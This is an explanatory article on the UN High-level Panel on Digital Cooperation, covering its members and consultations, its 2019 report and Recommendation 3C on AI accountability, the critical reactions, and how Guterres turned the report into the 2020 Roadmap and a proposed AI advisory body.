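# The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation: its co-chairs and members, its 2019 report and what followed

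## How the Panel was set up, who served on it and how it worked, 2018 to 2019

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the 20-member High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018 to advise on how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. Its co-chairs were Melinda Gates, the American philanthropist, and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The Panel finished its work on 10 June 2019, when it gave Guterres its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*.

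AI was a small part of the Panel's brief, and only one of its recommendations dealt directly with AI. The Panel matters to the UN's work on AI mainly because of the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which Guterres issued in June 2020. According to the Panel's official UN web page, *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, the Roadmap builds on the Panel's recommendations and makes cooperation on AI one of eight areas for action.

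### Appointment and mandate

A Secretary-General can convene a panel, choose its members and publish its advice, but only governments can commit their countries to following it. The usual argument for such panels is that prominent members have enough influence to get decision-making bodies to take up their recommendations. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, doubted this in a 2019 critique of the Panel, arguing that famous names give only an impression of effectiveness.

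The UN kept the Panel's mandate narrow from the start. The UN's 2018 *Fact Sheet* promised "full respect of Member State and industry prerogatives" and said that the Panel would not seek to create new structures or treaties.

That caution went back to an earlier dispute over who should lead on the internet. Governments make multilateral decisions among themselves, while multi-stakeholder processes also include companies, civil society, academics and the technical bodies that keep the internet running. At the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in two phases in 2003 and 2005, China wanted governments to lead and the United States wanted the private sector to lead, according to an analysis in CircleID (2018), an online outlet on internet policy. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, set up a working group of 40 people from inside and outside government to seek a solution.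 The summit accepted the group's multi-stakeholder approach and created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which the UN convenes to discuss internet policy and which takes no binding decisions. Kleinwächter, Kettemann and colleagues (2019) write in *Towards a Global Framework for Cyber Peace and Digital Cooperation* that officials and others were meant to discuss new problems at the IGF, then look for solutions in the institutions with a mandate to decide.

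The dispute was still unresolved in January 2018, when another UN working group, on "enhanced cooperation" in internet policy, failed to reach consensus. A month later Guterres told the Munich Security Conference that he did not intend the UN to take "a leadership role" on the internet, but that it could be a platform where the different parties met. He added that AI made the discussion more pressing.

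Guterres announced the Panel at a press conference on 12 July 2018. Digital technology was changing economies and societies "at warp speed", he said in the United Nations' *Noon briefing of 12 July 2018* (2018), while "the current means and levels of international cooperation are unequal to the challenge". His examples of a "dark side of innovation" were cybersecurity threats, cyberwarfare, hate speech and violations of privacy. He mentioned AI separately, with blockchain and robotics, as an example of how fast new technology was arriving. He also expected technology to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states adopted in 2015 to meet by 2030. The journalists did not ask about the Panel; their questions were about Zimbabwe, Syria, migration and the World Cup.

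Officials had been preparing the Panel for about a year, in consultations with more than 120 member states, industry and civil society. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who became one of the two heads of its secretariat, said in UN News' *UN chief pushes for greater benefits from new technology* that Guterres also wanted to keep the "competitive" approach that marked talks on trade, data and security from taking over digital issues in general. The term "digital cooperation" served the same purpose. In its report, the Panel defined it as the ways people work together on the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology, to get the most benefit and the least harm.

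The Panel's tasks were to map trends in digital technology, identify gaps in policy, research and information, and propose ways of strengthening international cooperation. Its members served in a personal capacity. Guterres expected a final report within nine months, and donors would pay for a small secretariat in New York and Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018). The report came almost eleven months after the Panel was announced, but within nine months of its first meeting.

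### The co-chairs and members

Gates had worked at Microsoft from 1987 to 1996, helping to develop multimedia products. As co-chair of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, she brought experience of global health and development, and a particular interest in women and girls. Ma had founded Alibaba in 1999 and was still its executive chairman. He was already an SDG advocate for the UN and an adviser on young entrepreneurs and small business to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

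The co-chairs' public statements were mostly about access. On her appointment, Gates called technology "just a tool" and said the poorest people would use it to improve their lives if they had equal access to it. Ma predicted that every industry would soon be digital and that people with "the access and training" to use the technology would benefit. When the report came out, Gates said in the United Nations' *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations* that developing countries and marginalised communities must have a say in how the world uses these technologies. Ma described a Rwandan farmer who sold coffee to Chinese consumers by smartphone, and compared withholding the internet with withholding electricity a century earlier, according to *Ma, Gates-Led UN Panel Releases ‘Digital Cooperation’ Report* on Alizila, Alibaba's own news site. Neither co-chair mentioned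 AI in these remarks.

The other 18 members are below, with the posts they held when the report came out.

| Member | Country | Post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mohammed Al Gergawi | United Arab Emirates | Minister of Cabinet Affairs and the Future |
| Yuichiro Anzai | Japan | Senior Advisor, Japan Society for the Promotion of Science |
| Nikolai Astrup | Norway | Minister of Digitalisation |
| Vinton Cerf | United States | Google Vice President and Chief Internet Evangelist |
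| Fadi Chehadé | United States | Chairman, Chehadé & Company |
| Sophie Soowon Eom | South Korea | Founder, Adriel AI and Solidware |
| Isabel Guerrero Pulgar | Chile | Director, IMAGO Global Grassroots; Lecturer, Harvard Kennedy School |
| Marina Kaljurand | Estonia | Chair, Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace |
| Bogolo Kenewendo | Botswana | Minister for Investment, Trade and Industry |
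| Marina Kolesnik | Russia | Senior executive and entrepreneur |
| Doris Leuthard | Switzerland | Former President and Federal Councillor |
| Cathy Mulligan | United Kingdom | Visiting Fellow, Imperial College Centre for Cryptocurrency |
| Akaliza Keza Ntwari | Rwanda | Technology advocate and entrepreneur |
| Edson Prestes | Brazil | Professor of Informatics, Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul |
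| Kira Radinsky | Israel | Data Science Director, eBay |
| Nanjira Sambuli | Kenya | Manager for digital equality advocacy, World Wide Web Foundation |
| Dhananjayan Sriskandarajah | Australia | Head of Oxfam GB |
| Jean Tirole | France | Chairman, Toulouse School of Economics |

Several members changed jobs during the Panel's term. When it began, Astrup was Norway's minister of international development, Leuthard was in the Swiss government, and Sriskandarajah ran CIVICUS, a civil society alliance based in Johannesburg.

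Four members were serving ministers when they were appointed, and Kaljurand was a former foreign minister who had twice sat on the UN's expert group on information security. Cerf co-designed TCP/IP, the protocols that let separate computer networks exchange data, and later chaired the board of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. Chehadé ran ICANN from 2012 to 2016 and led its move to independence from the US government. Tirole had won the 2014 Nobel prize in economics for work on how to understand and regulate markets. Sambuli and Sriskandarajah came from civil society. Sambuli campaigned for equal access to the web, especially for women, and Sriskandarajah had led large campaigning organisations.

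Four members had a background in AI or robotics, and together their experience was fairly representative of applied AI in 2018. Anzai had done research on human and machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and chaired the Japanese government's council on AI strategy. Prestes led a robotics research group and chaired a working group of the engineering association IEEE on a standard for "ethically driven" robots. Radinsky had built algorithms at Microsoft Research to spot early signs of riots and epidemics. Eom had founded a company that used machine learning to predict financial risk, then another that sold AI-driven marketing.

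### The secretariat and its donors

Gill and Jovan Kurbalija ran the secretariat as joint executive directors and sat with the Panel ex officio. Gill had joined the Indian foreign service in 1992 and was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In 2017 he helped set up an Indian government task force on AI. He also chaired the group of government experts discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the only UN negotiation that already dealt with handing decisions about killing to machines. He later became the Secretary-General's Technology Envoy, and Digital Watch's *IGF Leadership Panel Event* lists him under that title.

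Kurbalija, a Serbian-born specialist in law and diplomacy, knew internet governance. He had founded DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats in digital policy, and headed the Geneva Internet Platform. He had also served on Annan's working group in 2004 and 2005, then advised the chairman of the IGF until 2010.

Gill described the Panel's budget as "modest". Annex IV of the Panel's report lists the donors, among them China, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland, the Ford Foundation and the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body concerned with catastrophic risks. Each of those three countries had a national on the Panel. The Emirati member, Al Gergawi, was a serving minister throughout, and the Swiss member, Leuthard, was one when she was appointed.

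### Meetings and consultation

The Panel met in person three times, once more than the UN had first planned. At the first meeting, in New York in September 2018, members divided the work into three tracks: the values that should underpin cooperation, the methods and mechanisms for it, and priority areas for action. A UN information note gives examples of those areas, including data, inclusive development, human rights and human agency, and digital trust and security. AI was not one of them, and the Panel eventually dealt with it mainly under human rights and human agency.

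The Panel held its second meeting in Geneva on 22 and 23 January 2019, where Guterres addressed the members by video link (International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2019). They discussed what they had learned on study visits and began to identify areas for recommendations. The third meeting was in Helsinki in April, where the Finnish foreign ministry brought them together with the EU's Global Tech Panel, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. Between meetings the Panel held online town halls, normally on the first Monday of the month, and sent people to technology hubs in China, India, Israel, Kenya and Silicon Valley.

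The Panel consulted in two phases. In autumn 2018 the Panel and its staff collected concerns and ideas, and in spring 2019 they asked outsiders to criticise the draft recommendations. *The Panel's Engagement*, the United Nations' annex on this work, reports 125 activities. The largest group was 44 digital policy events that others organised and the Panel or its staff attended. The rest were 28 briefings, 22 online meetings with experts, 11 visits, 10 workshops and 10 town halls. An open call between October 2018 and January 2019 brought in 167 written submissions. Altogether the Panel counted more than 4,000 people from 104 states, along with 203 companies and 125 civil society organisations.

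These figures measure contact, so someone who sat through a briefing may count the same as someone who argued over a draft. The Panel's breakdown of about 1,200 "core participants" is more informative. Women made up 40% of them and people under 30 just 3%. North America accounted for 20% and Europe for 19%, compared with 13% for sub-Saharan Africa and 8% for Latin America and the Caribbean. South, Central, East and Southeast Asia, where more than half the world's people live, together accounted for 14%. About a fifth of participants had a global remit and were not assigned to a region, so North America and Europe accounted for about half of those who were. The Panel admitted that it "did not wholly avoid a skew towards male and Western voices", though it thought its figures compared well with similar exercises in the technology sector. It singled out the lack of young people as a problem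 for later efforts.

### Objections to the membership

Criticism of the Panel's membership began around the time of its first meeting. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, wrote the *Open letter on the establishment of the UN Secretary General's High-Level Panel* with Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International. The groups welcomed the Panel and its gender balance, but thought it "weighted towards business", with too few members from civil society and from the global South. They were also concerned that several members came from multinationals with "vested interests" in how the world coordinates digital policy, and doubted that nine months was enough for so broad a mandate.

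The list of members largely supports them. Seven of the 20 ran or worked for companies, including Alibaba, Google and eBay. Only Sambuli and Sriskandarajah came from advocacy organisations, and adding Gates and Guerrero brings the number from non-profits to four. Thirteen members were nationals of North American or European countries (including Russia), Israel, Japan, South Korea or Australia.

The UN defended the Panel's membership by arguing that digital technology cuts across sectors and borders, so the Panel needed a mix of disciplines, regions, sexes and ages, including several people under 35 because the young will live longest with the results. The Roadmap called this mix "unprecedented". That seems overstated, since Annan's working group had already brought together governments, companies, civil society and academics in 2004.

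The rule that members served in a personal capacity is the better argument, and the letter's signatories accepted part of it. Government representatives have to defend their governments' positions, which had helped to deadlock earlier UN groups, but the Panel's members did not. The rule does less to address commercial interests. Ma was still executive chairman of Alibaba while he co-chaired the Panel, and he had been promoting his own "electronic world trade platform" since 2016. CircleID noted this link and one between Gates and Microsoft, which was lobbying for a "Digital Geneva Convention" against cyberwar. The second link is weaker, as Gates had left the company 22 years earlier. CircleID did not treat either link as a conflict of interest, and seemed to hope that the two corporate projects might help.

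Critics had different objections to the Panel's membership. The open letter objected that people who had worked on internet governance since the 2005 summit seemed to have been excluded. This was only partly right, since Chehadé had spent years at ICANN and Kurbalija at the IGF. A columnist for APC wrote in 2019 that he had been glad the Panel did not consist only of "usual suspects", but worried that it was "largely made up of digital insiders" under two chairs from the corporate and philanthropic sides of "Big IT". He and the Internet Governance Project both wrote after the report came out, and neither traced any particular recommendation to a company's interests.

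The Panel met some of the letter's procedural requests. The signatories had asked for a public call for contributions, which the Panel issued in October 2018, and a chance to comment on drafts, a version of which it offered the following spring. Its listed partners in the consultation included APC, Access Now and the Chinese rivals Alibaba and JD.com.

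## What the 2019 report proposed, and what it said about AI

The Panel concluded that there were already plenty of places to discuss digital technology, but that they worked badly together. It put the number of mechanisms for digital cooperation at over a thousand and identified six gaps. Many governments gave digital issues a low priority. Technical and standards bodies often left out developing countries and marginalised groups. The mechanisms overlapped, and newcomers with small budgets struggled to take part. Institutions with separate remits handled different parts of the same issue, so one might treat data as a matter of technical standards, another as trade and a third as human rights. Policymakers lacked reliable evidence. Governments, companies and civil society did not trust each other enough to cooperate well.

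Guterres took a similar view, telling the General Assembly on the day of the launch that the systems for governing digital technology were "old, fragmented and reactive", according to UN News' *UN makes 'declaration of digital interdependence', with release of tech report*.

### The declaration and the recommendations

The report begins with a Declaration of Digital Interdependence, which the Panel invited everyone to support. The declaration describes humanity as still "in the foothills" of the digital age and lists several dangers, among them "dangerous adventurism among states", exploitation by companies and "regulation that stifles innovation and trade". UN News mistakenly reported the last of these as the stifling of necessary regulation. Supporters would commit to using affordable technology for economic growth, equality, peace and human rights. The Internet Governance Project complained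 that the vision was too vague for anyone to dispute, and that it committed people to goals without settling how to govern the technology.

The Panel made 11 recommendations in five sets:

- An inclusive digital economy and society. Every adult should have affordable access to digital networks, and to financial and health services through them, by 2030. The Panel also wanted alliances for sharing data and "digital public goods", policies to include women and marginalised groups, and agreed measures of inclusion.
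- Human and institutional capacity. Regional and global "help desks" would advise governments, companies and civil society on digital issues.
- Human rights and human agency. The Secretary-General should review how human rights norms apply to digital technology, and social media companies should work with governments and civil society on human rights concerns. Recommendation 3C, on AI, belongs to this set.
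- Trust, security and stability. A Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security would strengthen existing norms for the responsible use of technology.
- Global digital cooperation. The Secretary-General should consult on new mechanisms, with the aim of a Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation by the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. Regulation should follow a flexible "systems" approach.

Under the "systems" approach, competition and consumer agencies would work with companies and citizens on problems as they arise, and try out new rules on a small scale first. The Panel thought that principles, standards and certification should not have to wait for binding agreements. At the launch, Gates called public concern about weak internet governance legitimate. She said technology companies were starting to govern themselves but "smart regulation" was also necessary. Ma attributed most fears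 of the internet to developed economies that wanted to "hold on to yesterday".

The members did not all support every recommendation, but they endorsed the report as a whole "in the spirit of promoting digital cooperation" and noted where their views differed. They disagreed, for example, over digital ID, which can help people without papers open a bank account or claim a benefit but also gives governments a new way to track or exclude people.

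### Three models for digital cooperation

The Panel offered Guterres three models as a starting point for his consultation. In each, companies, civil society and technical experts would help write norms, but none of the new bodies could enforce them.

IGF Plus would build on the existing IGF, with four main parts. An Advisory Group would prepare the annual meetings and choose a few policy issues to focus on. A Cooperation Accelerator would bring together institutions and coalitions working on the same issue. A Policy Incubator would take requests to look at apparent gaps in regulation and check whether existing rules could fill them. If not, it would form a group of interested parties to draft a proposal for governments or other decision-making bodies. An Observatory and Help Desk would monitor trends and direct requests for help, for instance with drafting a law, to organisations that could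 provide it. A trust fund would pay for IGF Plus out of voluntary contributions.

The distributed co-governance architecture would copy the way engineers have long run much of the internet. In bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, people with an interest in a technical problem form a group, agree on a solution and publish it for others to adopt. The Panel proposed extending this method to social and economic questions. "Digital cooperation networks" would each form around one issue and write norms for it. Support platforms would host these networks, and a "network of networks" would loosely coordinate them. The norms would be voluntary, but governments could use them as a model for regulation or law.

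The digital commons architecture would focus on using technology for the SDGs and on preventing social harm. Multi-stakeholder "tracks" would do the work, each led by a UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or a multi-stakeholder forum. Annual meetings would bring the results together. The tracks would produce shared solutions and guidance, and governments and companies would again decide whether to adopt them.

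The three models differ mainly in who starts the work and how close it stays to the UN. To take an example the Panel did not use, suppose a consumer group wants a standard for auditing the algorithms that banks use to approve loans. Under IGF Plus, the group would ask the Policy Incubator, which would first check whether banking and discrimination law already dealt with the problem. Under distributed co-governance, the group would form a network with willing banks, statisticians and regulators, and together they would publish a voluntary standard. Under the digital commons architecture, the organisation leading a track on, say, financial inclusion would collect examples of biased lending and of audits that had worked, then share them at the annual meeting. In all three cases, a bank could ignore the result until a national regulator made it compulsory.

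### Recommendation 3C

Recommendation 3C is only a few sentences long. It deals with "autonomous intelligent systems" and has four main parts.

The Panel first asked developers to design these systems so that people can explain the systems' decisions. It did not specify who should receive the explanation or how detailed it should be. An explanation that shows a rejected borrower what would have changed the decision may be of little use to a regulator who wants to know how the system treats thousands of borrowers.

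Next, the Panel said that humans should be accountable for how they use these systems. It pointed out that legal systems assume decisions can be traced to a person, and worried that people could avoid responsibility by blaming a machine. It said that those who developed the technology, those who chose its training data, and those who decided to deploy it in a particular situation might be liable. It did not propose a rule for dividing liability between them, so in the lending example, the bank, its software supplier and the company that sold the data could each still blame the other two.

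The third part calls for audits and certification schemes to check that AI systems comply with engineering and ethical standards. The Panel wanted those standards developed through both multi-stakeholder and multilateral processes. It did not say who would carry out the audits, which standard they would use or what would happen to a company that failed. Few standards of this kind existed in 2019. The Panel mentioned the IEEE's work on ethics for autonomous systems, but Prestes's group there was still writing its standard.

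The fourth and strictest part is that people should not delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. In the body of the report, the Panel applied this to lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets on their own, and supported Guterres's call to ban them. The recommendation does not mention weapons or a ban. Read literally, it could also cover a program that decides which patient gets an intensive care bed, or a driverless car that has to choose between two collisions. The Panel did not say whether it meant to include such cases.

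Recommendation 3C ends by calling for more cooperation on how to apply standards and principles, such as transparency and freedom from bias, in different social settings. In effect, the Panel left the details to later talks. That was reasonable for an advisory group with nine months and a mandate covering all digital technology, but it meant that no government or company could comply with 3C as written, or be shown to have broken it.

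The recommendation is about AI systems that make decisions affecting individuals. It does not address the possibility of developers losing control of a much more capable system.

### Other passages on AI

The Panel gave its reasons for recommendation 3C in the chapter on human rights and security. Machine learning systems find patterns in data, so they can automate existing discrimination if the data are biased or leave some groups out. The Panel warned that this discrimination is often too subtle to notice, even when it affects who gets a home loan or health care. It wanted people to use AI with extreme caution in decisions about anyone's rights or opportunities, and to give those affected a meaningful chance to appeal. The Panel did not include the right to appeal in 3C, though it would probably help a rejected borrower more than anything the recommendation does contain.

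Elsewhere in the chapter, the Panel described AI as a threat to trust and security. It was concerned about deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI), AI-assisted cyberattacks, and states keeping technological breakthroughs secret. Recommendation 3C offers little help with these problems because audits and certification depend on developers' cooperation, and criminals making deepfakes and states hiding their research are unlikely to cooperate.

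The Panel declined to forecast whether AI and automation would destroy more jobs than they created, but it expected disruption and called for "significant efforts" to help the workers affected.

### Comparison with the OECD principles

On 22 May 2019, less than three weeks before the Panel published its own principles for AI, 42 countries signed up to the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The United States was among them but China was not, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*. The drafting history published by the OECD (2019) shows that an expert group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and that a committee approved the draft in March. The OECD's text was therefore largely settled before the Panel held its last meeting in April.

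Both texts say that people should be able to understand what AI systems do and that someone should be accountable for them. The OECD principles add that explanations should allow people harmed by a system's output to challenge it. A separate OECD principle on safety says AI systems must be "robust, safe and secure throughout their life cycle", whereas Recommendation 3C makes only a general reference to engineering standards. The Panel also called for audits and certification and opposed letting machines make life-and-death decisions, neither of which the OECD principles did.

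The bigger difference was in who had endorsed each text. The OECD principles are not legally binding, but governments adopted them, and the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of principles drawn from them. Recommendation 3C was advice from 20 people, some of whom may not have agreed with it. Its main advantage was that it went to the UN, where every country has a seat, including the many developing countries that belong to neither the OECD nor the G20.

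### Reactions in 2019

Most of the people who responded to the report were more interested in the governance models than in AI, partly because of what the UN asked them. The call for comments in the Internet Governance Forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019) concentrated on the fifth set of recommendations and IGF Plus. Seven governments sent written contributions, all European except Australia. APC and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, commented at length without mentioning recommendation 3C.

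Those who did discuss AI disagreed about where it belonged. Kleinwächter and colleagues wanted four linked frameworks, on peace, the economy, rights and AI, to start at the IGF. William Drake of Columbia University, who contributed to the same book, thought the IGF was the wrong place. He argued in *Considerations on the High-Level Panel's "Internet Governance Forum Plus" Model* (CircleID, 2019) that AI needs case-by-case treatment, that some AI issues may not need international cooperation at all, and that the IGF should take up only those that clearly involve internet governance. Under his approach, financial regulators would handle the lending standard.

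Drake's main complaint was that the Panel gave too little detail about the models, which he considered its most important product. They took up just three of the report's 47 pages. He acknowledged that the 2005 proposal for the original IGF had also been short, but that was for a place to talk, whereas IGF Plus was supposed to produce policies and norms. He also doubted that regulators would welcome an outside group offering to fill gaps in their rules. The UN's working group on enhanced cooperation had spent years arguing over whether such gaps existed.

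Others asked why new bodies would succeed where existing ones had struggled. The Internet Governance Project pointed out that the IGF already had "dynamic coalitions" to do much of what the Panel wanted from the Cooperation Accelerator. It liked the idea of networks that study norms, but thought a research group could do the same job and saw little incentive for anyone to follow the results. It predicted the report would probably have no impact on internet governance.

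APC was more hopeful and chose IGF Plus as its preferred model in its *Response to the report of the UN Secretary General's High Level Panel* (2019). But it asked who would pay for it, since voluntary donations had not been enough even for the existing IGF. It also wanted governments to formally commit to taking part. According to Taylor, in *Our Response to the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation Report*, RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also supported building on the IGF and asked for contributions from every kind of stakeholder.

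The Internet Society questioned whether IGF Plus could have "multi-stakeholder and multilateral legitimacy" at the same time, as the Panel intended. It feared that a forum trying to be both would make unreasonable compromises and do neither well, and preferred an IGF that stayed out of negotiations and passed issues on to the right institutions. This seems to be the most serious objection, because governments had little reason to act on proposals from a forum they did not control, but if they controlled it, the other participants would lose much of their influence. Panel member Vinton Cerf also saw a fairly modest role for the IGF. In his preface to the book by Kleinwächter and colleagues, he wrote that it was probably not the right forum for solving problems, but could report on progress and draw attention to what worked.

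The UN and its supporters answered some of these points at the IGF's annual meeting in Berlin that November. Fabrizio Hochschild, the UN official in charge of the follow-up, argued that existing mechanisms were not good enough, and that without better cooperation the internet could split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official, said that IGF Plus could overcome some of the old disagreements over how to organise internet governance. Other speakers noted that the three models were compatible, so governments did not have to choose just one. Germany promised the IGF $1 million, as Digital Watch's *Internet governance and digital cooperation* (2019) records. This helped the existing forum, but APC's question about how to pay for a larger one remained open.

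Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a veteran scholar of internet governance, came closest to defending the Panel. In CircleID's *The UN Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019), he called its diagnosis excellent but was less sure about its proposed solutions, because few governments like to share power and the large ones were already fighting over technology. He thought IGF Plus could connect governments' separate negotiations on trade, weapons, human rights and AI, but did not expect this to happen soon. He suggested reading the report as an agenda for the 2020s, to have ready if relations between governments improved.

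## How the report became the 2020 Roadmap

Guterres took a year to respond to the Panel. After its report came out in June 2019, the UN contacted member states and more than 300 organisations about it. More than 100 replied, and some offered to lead discussions on particular recommendations. Hochschild, who was also preparing the UN's 75th anniversary, coordinated the follow-up. Guterres then responded with the Roadmap, a 20-page report to the General Assembly. He launched it on 11 June 2020, although the official text, the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), is dated 29 May.

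### The round tables and their champions

The UN set up eight round tables of experts to discuss whether and how to carry out the Panel's recommendations. It chose "champions" to lead each group based on their experience and earlier involvement with the Panel, and to include a mix of regions and sectors. An annex to the illustrated edition of the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020) lists the champions and other participants.

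Several champions already had links to the Panel. Norway, whose digitalisation minister had been a member, helped lead the group on digital public goods. The United Arab Emirates, which had given the Panel money and had a member on it, led the group on the three governance models with Germany and Hochschild's office. Access Now, which had signed the open letter criticising the Panel's membership, was a champion for human rights. Microsoft, the only company among the champions, helped lead the group on digital trust and security. It had been lobbying for an international convention on that subject. The co-chairs' own organisations, Alibaba and the Gates Foundation, joined the group on connectivity.

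The AI group had six champions: the governments of Finland and France, UNESCO, the UN's data innovation unit Global Pulse, Hochschild's office and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, especially AI. More than 40 others took part, including OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft, Tsinghua University and the Brazilian university where Panel member Edson Prestes taught. Of the 11 national governments in the group, only those of Brazil, Ghana and Malaysia were from middle-income countries, and none were from low-income ones. The annex does not list the US or Chinese government in any of the eight groups. This was a serious gap for AI, because most of the leading developers were in those two countries.

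The Panel's recommendation 3C, published in 2019, said that life-and-death decisions should not be delegated to machines. In the Future of Life Institute's 2021 podcast *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction*, staff member Emilia Javorsky welcomed this line as a result of the group's joint effort, but the credit for it belongs to the Panel.

The idea of a UN advisory body on AI, which is not in 3C, does seem to have come from the group. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Global AI governance at the UN*, the champions recommended a body that would build countries' capacity to develop and use AI, bring in those missing from global discussions, and apply AI to the SDGs. This account comes from a participant, but the UN's one-page summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the same three purposes almost word for word.

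### The pandemic and the eight areas for action

The Roadmap's eight areas for action match the subjects of the round tables: connectivity, digital public goods, inclusion, capacity-building, human rights, AI, trust and security, and the structure of digital cooperation.

Guterres published the Roadmap in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which made the Panel's case for wider internet access more urgent. Work and schooling had moved online, but 3.6 billion people did not use the internet. Only 19% of people in the least developed countries did, compared with 87% in developed countries. Guterres therefore wanted connectivity to be part of emergency planning and aid. Attacks on hospitals and the World Health Organization gave new support to the Panel's concerns about security, as did the more than 18 million malware and phishing messages using the disease as bait that one email provider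 saw each day during a week in April 2020. Governments using apps to trace infections also had to weigh control of the virus against privacy.

Guterres added one subject, the effect of digital technology on the environment, which he noted the Panel had not explicitly covered. He cited a forecast that information and communications technology would use up to 20% of the world's electricity, a third of that in data centres. He also hoped new technology would help people monitor and protect the environment. But he proposed no action on energy use, and none of the eight areas deals with it.

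The table compares the Panel's 11 recommendations with his response.

| Panel's recommendation | Guterres's response in 2020 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A: affordable access for every adult by 2030 | Kept the date, and promised work on a minimum standard of access, a definition of "affordable" and new sources of investment | Accepted |
| 1B: an alliance to share digital public goods | Welcomed the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which had already formed | Accepted |
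| 1C: policies to include women and marginalised groups | Promised an informal coalition, a map of existing programmes and national action plans | Accepted |
| 1D: agreed measures of inclusion | Backed annual scorecards and asked donors to pay for the data | Accepted, subject to funding |
| 2: regional and global help desks | Promised a training network that could also pass requests for help to suitable organisations | Softened |
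| 3A: a review of how human rights norms apply to digital technology | Asked the UN human rights office for guidance on checking new technologies for harm to rights | Softened |
| 3B: social media companies to work with governments and civil society on human rights | Called on technology leaders to acknowledge these rights publicly and act on them | Softened |
| 3C: explanation, accountability, audits and limits on AI systems | Promised an advisory body on AI and supported the line on life-and-death decisions | Softened |
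| 4: a Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security | Said UN staff would explore a possible statement | Deferred |
| 5A: new mechanisms, and a Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation in 2020 | Promised a Technology Envoy in 2021 and changes to the IGF, but kept consulting on the three models | Partly accepted, partly deferred |
| 5B: a flexible "systems" approach to regulation | Supported involving companies and civil society early, without a specific measure | Softened |

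Guterres accepted proposals most readily when work had already begun or the UN could act by itself, and was more cautious when governments would have to agree. Instead of the Panel's proposed commitment on trust and security, he suggested only "a broad and overarching statement" for all member states to endorse, which companies and civil society could sign later. UN staff would first explore with governments "whether and how" to pursue even that statement.

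This was partly because two UN groups were already discussing how states should behave online, and Guterres did not want to duplicate their technical work. He argued that a universal statement would involve developing countries and draw more political attention to the subject. That is plausible, but a general statement would probably have done less to make anyone follow existing norms than the Panel intended.

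### AI: from demands on systems to a body for advice

Guterres fully endorsed only one of Recommendation 3C's four main demands, that people should not delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. This matched his existing call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He discussed the principle only in connection with weapons and, like the Panel, left unclear how far it applied beyond them. He also warned about the use of deepfakes to influence public opinion, and wrote that facial recognition and digital identification must not erode human rights or worsen discrimination.

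Most of Guterres's discussion of AI was about cooperation between countries, where he identified three gaps. First, developing countries were largely missing from the main forums on AI, although they could benefit greatly from the technology. He noted that one of the newer forums, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, was led mainly by like-minded governments. Second, coordination was poor. Companies, countries and international bodies had produced more than 160 sets of AI principles, with no common platform to bring them together. Third, public authorities needed more expertise, both to oversee AI and to use it for the SDGs. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, held an annual summit called AI for Good to help with this, but he thought a broader, more systematic effort was needed.

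The Secretary-General proposed "a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global artificial intelligence cooperation". Its members would come from governments, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups, and it would advise him and the wider world. Members could also share good practice, publicise the work of other UN agencies and exchange views on "standardization and compliance efforts".

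The Roadmap set out what the UN would do, whereas 3C had set out what developers and users of AI systems should do. The Panel's demands for explainable decisions and human accountability appeared only in a footnote quoting 3C, as did audits and certification. Guterres came closest to those last two when he suggested that members of the new body could discuss compliance. In the earlier example of a bank that uses an algorithm to approve loans, 3C called for someone to audit the algorithm, while under the Roadmap officials, banks and researchers might have met to compare ways of auditing it.

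There were good reasons for the change. Guterres had no power to make companies submit to audits, and another set of principles would have added to the 160 he was complaining about. A body with members from every region could also have given developing countries a voice they lacked at the OECD. But an advisory body was a better answer to the first gap than to the other two. It could recommend training for officials but was not equipped to provide much of it, and it would be one more forum in a field the Panel had already found crowded. Nothing in the Roadmap replaced the Panel's idea of checking whether AI systems met a standard.

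The new body also had a narrower purpose than some members of the AI round table might have wanted. The Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge work on catastrophic risks from AI, and OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to build much more general systems. Guterres called for "safe" AI but did not discuss whether developers could lose control of such systems.

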